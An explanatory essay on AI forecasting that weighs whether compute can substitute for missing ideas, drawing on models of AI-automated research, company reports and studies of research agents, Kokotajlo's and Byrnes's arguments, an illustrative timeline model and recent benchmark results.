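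There is little evidence on how much each point raises productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet found a clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. However, they say the effect of each point has been growing, so the loop may still become strong enough.

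The 9% could easily be too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the first number in the product rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but we can't tell from the available data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

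The loop can also weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, experiment compute, inference compute (used to run finished models), training compute and data as possible bottlenecks. They call Whitfill and Wu's results on how well labour and experiment compute substitute for each other inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are co-authors.

Suppose training a model takes two steps, each accounting for half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. However efficient that step becomes, the whole process can at most double in efficiency. These figures match those in the table for σ = 0.5 because the two steps are complements. AI would speed up progress at first, but progress would then slow until AI could help with the other step.

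METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task people also compete on. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that agents use up the easy ideas quickly and that running them for longer doesn't produce harder ones, but the evidence is weak because the agents' curve comes from one run on one task.

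Training compute can set a limit of its own. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100, and improving it to 1,000 adds nothing. Researchers would have to wait for larger training runs before their better algorithms paid off. They give a reason for doubting that things are this bad, which is that companies have looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find methods that make better use of small ones.

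Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will be good at improving benchmark scores but less able to make major breakthroughs, such as a model that learns efficiently in new environments. AI research would then accelerate within known methods. But they also allow that an agent trying to improve a benchmark score might stumble on a highly efficient learning algorithm, turning narrow progress into broad progress. Their model doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes.

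### The tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Capability and efficiency each limit research output when the numbers of chips and people are fixed.

With unlimited AI labour, the tasks that only people can do limit output to

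L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ now measures how easily output on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, people and AI together can produce at most about six times what the people could produce alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times.

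The other limit is the number of AI researchers the chips can run. At a company with 1,000 human researchers whose chips can run AI that does the work of another 1,000, output can at most double, even if AI can do every task. As AI becomes more capable, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks. Without more chips, it can increase AI labour only by running each AI researcher on less compute. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

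Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency research by dividing the yearly growth in how much work AI does per unit of compute (0.92 in natural logarithms) by the growth in research staff (0.86). The ratio is 1.07, just above the 1 required for an explosion. At that ratio, doubling cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only growth from better software, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

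The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency ratio and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by about a factor of ten, more than for any other input.

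This result agrees fairly well with that of Cunningham and colleagues, but the two are not independent. Both rely on similar growth rates for algorithms and research staff, and in both the ratio of these rates is close to 1.

Tadepalli also deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model. All the compute in it runs AI researchers, so it can show how far they might replace people but not whether they would run short of compute for experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute may be one of the biggest bottlenecks. If experiments are also essential to research, a fixed supply of them would set a third limit.

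The model's measure of difficulty is also a problem if AI is missing an idea. It rates a task as harder if it takes a person longer, but an idea that might take only an afternoon to have could still be beyond every living researcher. An AI system that can do a month of routine engineering has a long time horizon without being any closer to such an idea. The model also treats choosing research directions better than any person as doing the same task more efficiently, so it leaves out the possibility that AI finds ideas people would have missed.

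### What AI research agents had done by late 2026

Companies produce most of the figures on how much research AI does, and they measure it in their own ways. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This figure is based on how long the agents ran, and OpenAI cautions that such measures are hard to connect to research progress.

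The report also found that in the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. The agents might be the cause, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

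OpenAI calls compute another factor limiting progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. After a security restriction that August, use of chips for experiments with OpenAI's newest class of models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which is a small hint that compute is scarce. Nobody knows how valuable those experiments were, so the episode doesn't show how much compute speeds up discovery.

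Anthropic published its own index of AI automation in 2026. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't see whether the automated share includes choosing research directions or is mainly coding and running experiments.

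Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic tested Claude's judgment by comparing its decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. That is a real improvement in choosing the next step, though Anthropic did the measuring. But making better decisions within research projects is different from proposing a new architecture or learning rule.

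The most thorough independent test of whole projects, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is small. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how a model that works on tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it has seen. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

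They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The failures were in judgment. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but dropped them after testing them on small or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal would work.

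Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. Ten times as much compute would probably not have helped, at least with these instructions. In one run, an agent did spend heavily to confirm a negative result across several models, but a better experimental design would have been more useful.

The study is limited by its sample of only two papers and by its reviewers, who knew that AI had written the submissions and who had already answered the questions in their own way. The original researchers had spent months on their papers, and Kirgis and colleagues did not give a human team the same six days. They did repeat one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its maker's agent software, and the result had nearly all the same faults.

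Other evidence suggests that proposing ideas may not be AI's weakest point. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others found that experts rated AI research ideas highly compared with people's, though a proposal can sound good and still fail. The agents in the case studies also started with sensible ideas, but they lacked the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one, and to start again when an approach failed.

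More compute might improve the agents' research judgment if developers could train them on it. During the runs, AI reviewers found many of the flaws in the agents' drafts that the human experts later named. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that reliably recognises good research could serve as a training signal, much like the automatic checks that developers use to train reasoning models. They could not tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

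## What each view implies for compute-based timelines

Until AI systems have that kind of judgment, a forecaster has to estimate how long a shortage of ideas could delay advanced AI and how much extra compute would shorten the delay. Kokotajlo tried to estimate this numerically in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*.

### A trillion times more compute

He asks readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that a project like GPT-3 could use 10³⁵ FLOP. He then asks how likely developers would be to build transformative AI by the end of 2020, and treats the answer as the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to build it with the ideas of 2020.

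Cotra's median requirement was close to 10³⁵ FLOP, so her forecast implies an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%, and said he would have answered 99% if he had ignored other people's doubts. He estimated that someone who answers 80% and otherwise accepts Cotra's model should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

He supported his answer with five projects that developers could attempt. One, Crystal Nights, would simulate evolution on a whole planet. Another, OmegaStar, would be a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain. It would play all 30,000 games in the Steam store, with as much time on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. This would take 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the budget, and the rest could be used to train it to predict text and video.

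A third project starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. Developers connect many copies into a group, where some copies split up a task and others do the parts. They build 50,000 of these groups, keep the best, vary them, and repeat for 50,000 generations. The fourth project runs engineering simulations a million times as detailed as today's and automatically searches over designs. In the last, called Neuromorph, researchers scan a human brain, fill in what the scan missed with plausible guesses, and run the result for a simulated year. Each run takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so they can try ten billion variations.

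The blogger nostalgebraist objected that these descriptions list inputs and leave the reader to imagine the outcomes. The case for the engineering project, for example, is only that more compute would presumably help engineering simulations. Nobody knows what a search would gain from running for 50,000 generations instead of 1,600. A smaller version of the office project could already have been run with GPT-3, but nobody had done it.

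Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the outcomes. He hadn't done so partly for length and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for advanced AI. He had hoped critics would explain why a particular project would fail. That is a fair request, but it requires critics to name the missing ingredient, and if there is one, nobody may know what it is.

One reader found a way to test Neuromorph. A well-studied nematode worm has only 302 neurons, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of compute at the time. Yet as far as the reader knew, nobody had produced a working simulated worm this way. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people, because their genes seem to specify each neuron individually. He also pointed to a 2005 study that used an evolutionary search to produce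 some worm-like behaviour. Neither of them had read the worm research closely, but Kokotajlo lowered his confidence in the project. The reader thought nobody had succeeded because a simulation leaves many details unspecified, and searching over all of them would soon exhaust any budget.

Kokotajlo later lowered his overall answer to 80%. He took off about five points for the chance that larger networks stop improving, and ten for the chance that long-term planning requires training on equally long tasks. The last five cover everything else, including an ingredient that none of the projects would find.

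His question also mixes the two roles of compute. The imagined researchers have five years to run enormous experiments, and they could have new ideas in that time. Someone could therefore answer 90% because they expect compute to replace ideas, or because they expect people to have the ideas quickly once they can test them. A model that separates these cases gives quite different dates.

### An illustrative model

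The numbers in this model are invented to show how the cases differ, and they are not a forecast. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and that this grows by g OOMs a year. If advanced AI needs 10ⁿ FLOP and nothing else, the wait in years is

wait = (n − 27) / g

If compute only enables the discovery, researchers first need enough of it to test the right idea, here 10²⁸ FLOP. After that, they have a 3% chance of finding the idea each year, however much compute they have. The median wait is then

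median wait = (28 − 27) / g + ln 2 / 0.03

The second term is 23 years, and compute does not appear in it.

| Case | What has to happen | Wait at 0.5 OOMs a year | Wait at 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | Compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP | 6 years | 3 years |
| Search finds the ingredient | Compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP | 16 years | 8 years |
| Compute only enables | Compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP, then somebody has the idea | About 25 years | About 24 years |

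Doubling the growth rate of compute would bring advanced AI three years sooner if nothing is missing, eight years sooner if a search has to find the missing ingredient, and one year sooner if people have to think of it. If compute instead stopped growing after three years, at 10²⁸·⁵ FLOP, advanced AI would never arrive in the first two cases, but the median wait in the third would still be 25 years.

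Nobody knows which case is true, so a forecaster should give each one a probability. The chance of advanced AI by a given year is the sum of each case's probability times the chance of success by that year in that case. For example, a forecaster might put 10% on nothing missing, 10% on search and 80% on enabling. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the chance of success by year 10 is 100% in the first case, 0% in the second and 21% in the third. The total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.21, or 27%.

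| Forecaster's weights (nothing missing, search, enabling) | Median at 0.5 OOMs a year | Median at 1 OOM a year | Chance within 10 years at 0.5 | Chance within 10 years at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 6 years | 3 years | 82% | 92% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 16 years | 8 years | 24% | 85% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 18 years | 17 years | 27% | 39% |

If compute grows slowly, the forecasters in the bottom two rows nearly agree. Their medians are two years apart and their ten-year chances are almost equal. If compute grows twice as fast, one of them cuts the wait in half and the other changes it by a year. Two people can therefore give the same date and still disagree sharply about how much a larger data centre, or a limit on data centres, would change it.

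Averaging the three waits would be a mistake. For the forecaster in the bottom row, the weighted average is 22 years but the median is 18, because an early success in one case counts regardless of how long the others would have taken.

The model's weakest assumption is that the yearly chance of finding the idea stays at 3%, since more experiments might well lead researchers to it sooner. If each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁸ FLOP raises that chance by half, from 3% to 4.5% and then 6.8%, the median wait falls from 25 years to about 11 at the slower growth rate, and from 24 to about 7 at the faster one. Compute still doesn't replace the idea, but it now has a large effect on the date. The evidence on how well compute and labour substitute for each other in research is consistent with either a fixed or a rising chance. AI systems that propose ideas themselves would shorten the wait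 further.

People can also look for the missing ingredient while a search runs. If the search is certain to succeed at 10³⁵ FLOP, advanced AI arrives by year 16. There is a 34% chance that people find the ingredient first, assuming they have a 3% chance each year from year 2 on. If the search can't find the ingredient at all, it sets no upper bound on the date.

### When effective compute stops meaning anything

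Forecasters usually track effective compute, which counts better methods as the extra compute that older methods would have needed. According to Epoch AI figures quoted by Astral Codex Ten, physical training compute has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, or just over one order of magnitude. The model's two growth rates roughly match the current growth of physical compute alone and of effective compute.

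The definition breaks down if an ingredient is missing. Suppose an old method scores 40 out of 100 on some ability, and more compute raises its score towards 60 but never past it. A new method scores 80. No amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, so the gain in efficiency is infinite. Before anyone found the new method, effective compute could have grown by ten OOMs while the score stayed below 60. On a chart, that growth would have looked like steady progress towards a goal the old method could not reach.

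Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* avoids this problem by estimating what more effective compute does after AI systems already match the best human researchers. Its guess is that each tenfold increase would let a company run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and more able by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability in a profession. It forecasts about six tenfold increases in the first year after full automation, which would add about seven standard deviations.

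These exchange rates come partly from the difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on exams that people also take. They may be reasonable for systems that already have every necessary ability. But a forecaster can't use them to estimate how close today's systems are to the best human researchers, because a system that lacks one of those abilities might improve on every exam and still lack it.

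Some measures of efficiency start only once somebody has reached a given level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach that level then falls. One calculation gives a factor of 60 a year, another a factor of 16, and the author expects about 20 for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200. These figures help predict how soon other developers can copy a leading model, but they are of little use for predicting when somebody will first reach a new level.

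Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is another example. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This gain in efficiency would have been impossible without a teacher that already had those capabilities.

Better training data is another part of the measured gain. Counting the later stages of training, Epoch AI's best guess is that software has become about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, methods would have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

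Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the algorithmic progress in AI came from better data. He relies mainly on experience and gives no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the claim plausible because developers now filter their text heavily and write synthetic examples for the tasks they want models to do well. If he is right, the trend should continue for abilities that developers can write examples of. A missing ingredient might be the ability to learn things nobody has examples of.

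### Algorithmic progress that needs more compute

Cotra's model multiplies trends in spending, prices and algorithms as if they were independent. That is a mistake if many algorithmic gains only appear in larger runs. Forethought works out the size of the problem from estimates that Gundlach and colleagues made for language models. Between 2017 and 2025, when training runs grew enormously, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been a factor of 155, or a doubling about every 13 months.

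In OOMs, the gain at fixed compute is 2.2 out of 4.3, or about half. Suppose that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, and that half of the algorithmic progress came from the larger runs. A forecaster who treats them as separate trends will add 0.5 OOMs a year to the projected growth in physical compute, while one who allows for the connection will add 0.25 OOMs a year plus half of that growth.

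| Physical growth, OOMs a year | Total growth if the trends are separate | Total growth if half the algorithmic gain needs scale | Years to gain 6 OOMs, separate | Years to gain 6 OOMs, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 | 3.4 |

The two methods agree as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, so past data can't easily distinguish them. They give different forecasts when spending slows, when a government limits the size of training runs, or when a boom speeds up compute growth. Even the figure of 155 overstates steady progress, because nearly all of it comes from one event, the replacement of LSTMs by transformers.

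Forethought also warns that each new level of compute may open up useful methods that nobody could have noticed before, and that there is no particular reason to expect the next group of methods to be as good or as numerous as the last. A forecaster who accepts this should be less confident in any extrapolation, including one that predicts slow progress.

### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on biological anchors

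Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, attacked the whole forecasting method in a fictional dialogue in 2021. He argued that Cotra's quantities, such as FLOP per second and the number of training examples, describe a way of building AI that may never produce advanced AI. He expected the estimates to be wildly off for whatever method succeeds. Earlier forecasters knew how much computing a brain does, but they did not know that a developer could get human-level intelligence by using that much compute. He thought Cotra's report repeated their mistake.

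He also suspected that if developers scaled up the exact design of GPT-3 to the size of a brain, its performance would level off not far beyond GPT-3's.

This did not make him expect advanced AI later than Cotra did. He thought that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. In his view, if an idea is missing, a forecast based on today's methods is too late, because the idea would cut the compute that advanced AI needs. In the illustrative model, the forecasters who put most of their weight on missing ideas got later dates only because the model gives them a low yearly chance that someone finds the idea.

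Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report does not assume that today's methods will produce advanced AI. It estimates when one expensive method would become affordable, and by then somebody will probably have used that method or found a cheaper one. He saw the result as a soft upper bound on the date, just as a search certain to succeed at 10³⁵ FLOP bounds the date in the illustrative model. Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, because preparing datasets and meeting other practical needs takes time, and too low for later decades, because people would probably have found a different route by then.

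An upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy method behind it works. Yudkowsky had called this assumption probably false, and Karnofsky called a slightly modified version probably true. His version combined a design not too far from GPT's with decades of further innovation and better training environments. That much innovation could include many missing ideas.

Yudkowsky also pointed to an old joke that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. Karnofsky answered that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the past few decades, judged by his own expected dates for advanced AI and even more so by Yudkowsky's. This exchange doesn't help decide whether an ingredient is missing, because a forecast that matches the joke could still be right.

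### Byrnes and the cheap algorithm

Byrnes believes that one important idea is missing, and that using it would take very little compute. His *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) argues for a version of this view. It assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally unlike today's neural networks, and that people can understand this algorithm but haven't found it.

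On that assumption, Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% fail. No company has built a transformative model at that price, but Byrnes argues that this proves little because nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. Cotra also multiplied the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP by 1,000, partly because neural networks need more data than the brain does, but an algorithm like the brain's would presumably learn from as little data as the brain.

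He thinks the multiplier should be less than one. The brain may use a circuit of 30 neurons to produce a regular rhythm. A computer could simulate every neuron and connection, or it could calculate a sine wave with one line of code. The 10²⁴ FLOP estimate is for the simulation, but a programmer who understood the algorithm would write the line of code.

Byrnes considered it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that developers would need less than ten years to get from understanding the algorithm to training transformative AI with it, and that the training would cost less than $10 million. He compared the time needed with the seven years deep learning took to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. Much of the hardware, software and expertise from that period would carry over.

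In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he goes much further, expecting that training a human-level system from scratch will take something like one gaming graphics card and about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to surpass human ability in nearly every field after zero to thirty person-years of further work. He estimates that the idea will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody really knows.

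His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. In his view, it works as one general learning algorithm that fits in a small genome. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. There are dozens of theories of how it works, but none has led to a practical system as capable as the cortex. He takes this as proof that researchers haven't yet found an important learning algorithm.

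The cortex shows that some algorithm of this kind exists, but not that AI needs it, since a different design might do the same work with more compute. Byrnes says he believes language models will never do so, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

If he is right, compute-based forecasts track an irrelevant quantity, because developers passed the necessary amount of compute years ago and the date depends only on when somebody has the idea. In the illustrative model, the first term of the enabling formula disappears, so doubling the growth of compute would save no time. A constant 5% chance a year of somebody having the idea would put about half the probability between years 5 and 25, which is close to his range.

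He also denies that today's trends in algorithmic progress would continue under the new approach. He argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their heavy reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like algorithm would need much less of both.

A commenter on the essay accepted that a new approach might exist but doubted that compute would be irrelevant. The commenter expected somebody to build a crude version before anybody finds the efficient one, using perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime. A company with a large cluster could then run the crude version, combine it with language models and start to automate research more than a year before anyone can train the full system on a graphics card. The commenter also estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled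 human level to far beyond the best players.

This is the more convincing account of how compute would matter if Byrnes is right about the algorithm. Extra compute would let a worse version of the idea succeed, which is Kokotajlo's argument about scale, but somebody would still have to come up with the idea. A company with a large cluster might therefore save a few years on refining the idea, but not on finding it.

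Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm only as useful tools, like the programming libraries researchers already use. Others have suggested to him that the models will find it themselves, but he thinks that by the time AI can do excellent research, it will already have the missing ability.

### Many missing ideas, or none

Some people expect that several ideas are missing. Byrnes describes and rejects one version of this view, that the brain is so complicated that reverse-engineering it could take far longer than 25 years. Lin's doubts about specifying a search space that contains the human brain suggest a similar view, as do those of the reader who thought Neuromorph would fail on details nobody can foresee.

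In the illustrative model, the wait grows quickly with the number of ideas needed. Suppose advanced AI needs three ideas and researchers have a 3% chance a year of finding each one. The median wait, including the two years to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, is about 55 years if they can look for all three at once and about 91 if each idea only makes sense after the one before. But the difficulty of the ideas matters more than their number. With a 30% chance a year for each, the median wait for three ideas in sequence would be about 11 years, much less than for a single idea with a 3% chance.

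The record of the past decade suggests that the field finds some kinds of ideas quickly. Two leading open models, for example, drew on 36 innovations, most of which gave modest gains in efficiency. Only one or two ideas on the scale of the transformer have appeared since 2012, depending on what one counts, so any estimate of their yearly rate is very uncertain.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to systems far beyond human ability. When he asks, many of them grant that important algorithmic changes could come first, but they then answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming. The percentage is his impression, and he disagrees with the people he is describing. If most forecasters do work this way, their published dates cover only the case in which no important idea is missing.

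There are good reasons to expect that no ideas are missing. Models have improved steadily over many orders of magnitude of compute, and researchers have repeatedly removed weaknesses without replacing the basic design. Forecasters who hold this view still need to estimate how much compute is enough, and Cotra's anchors are one way to do so. Even if nothing is missing, their forecasts could be wrong by a decade. In the illustrative model, raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³³ FLOP doubles the wait at the slower growth rate, from 6 years to 12, and raising it to 10³⁶ triples the wait to 18.

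### How Cotra's forecast fared

Tom Davidson's 2023 update to Cotra's forecast added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the parameters of both forecasts with what Epoch AI measured between 2020 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten draws on his comparison.

Both forecasts came close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, but did not account for longer training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch AI estimated at about 200%. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

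Cotra had said that she had studied this part of her model least. Her main source was the study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a model that nobody had trained. Later research found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where much remains to improve, than on easy ones, and image recognition had been an easy task.

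A rough calculation shows the effect of the growth rate. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, twelve orders of magnitude less than 10³⁵. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes about 22 years. If it grows 10.7 times a year, closing the gap takes just under 12 years, which gives 2032. Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

The correction raises growth from 0.56 to 1.03 OOMs a year, nearly the same change as between the two growth rates in the illustrative model. So, as in that model, its effect on the date depends on whether an idea is missing and whether a search can find it. If no idea is missing, or a search can find the missing one, the correction cuts the wait almost in half. If people must have the idea first, it changes little. The new date of 2030 keeps Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement, and the five years of data test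 only how fast compute and efficiency grew, not whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough.

Astral Codex Ten nevertheless thinks that the record supports Cotra on ideas as well. Yudkowsky had expected a shift in methods that no trend in algorithmic progress could capture, and by early 2026 no such shift had come. The trends mostly held. The one clear departure came around 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering a question, and Astral Codex Ten considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. It does credit Yudkowsky for predicting an earlier date than Cotra, since he had reasoned that either current methods would succeed soon or people would find better ones.

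*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the last. The essay infers that much of the recent progress came instead from the compute that models use while answering. It regards this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because it altered the relation between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. A commenter replied that the effect gave developers about two years of progress almost for free but can't continue for long, because a model that thinks for long enough soon costs more than a person.

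The essay also objects to the way Cotra averaged her anchors. Averaging works when each estimate is roughly right and the errors are independent. If five numbers, each off by a factor of two, are multiplied together, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor between four and five. But an unlimited error in one number makes the error in the product unlimited too. A missing ingredient that no search can find would cause an error of that kind, and Cotra's model allows for it only through the 10% probability it puts beyond the evolution anchor.

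The 2024 kink is the most useful part of this record for the question of missing ideas. People combined older ideas into reasoning training, which would not have helped small models, and models then improved faster than before. Anyone who thought in 2020 that language models lacked an ingredient for careful reasoning was arguably right. That ingredient arrived within a few years, and people who expected compute to let researchers find such things were also right.

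### Gaps that closed quickly

Since then, several apparent limits have disappeared within months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability with their past trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its combined index in September 2026, with a score of 166. Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering, so progress is still uneven.

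ARC-AGI-3 is the most striking case because it was designed to test a weakness that many people considered fundamental. It puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out what to do. People solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard software for running the test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of its past steps.

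In March, a forecaster could reasonably have counted learning in new environments as a missing ingredient. Six months later, that view was hard to defend, at least for environments like these. It is unclear from the record what closed the gap. OpenAI may have used more compute, trained on similar tasks, or found a new idea that it hasn't published. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from software that people designed, so the result depended partly on human ideas. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Results from simple games may not carry over to work that takes months and gives little feedback, where Cotra expected the hardest problems.

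The illustrative model can show how much such a surprise should change a forecast. Suppose the forecaster who puts 10% on nothing missing, 10% on search and 80% on enabling thinks a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3 is twice as likely to close in six months if nothing is missing as in either of the other cases. If the gap does close in that time, the weights become 18%, 9% and 73%, and the median wait at the slower growth rate falls from 18 years to 16.

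Three independent surprises of the same strength would raise the weight on the view that nothing is missing to 47% and cut the median to 6 years. But benchmark results are far from independent, because they tend to come from the same models, trained with the same methods. The forecaster also has to ask whether anybody would have noticed the opposite evidence, since solved benchmarks make news but abilities that nobody can yet measure don't appear on any chart.
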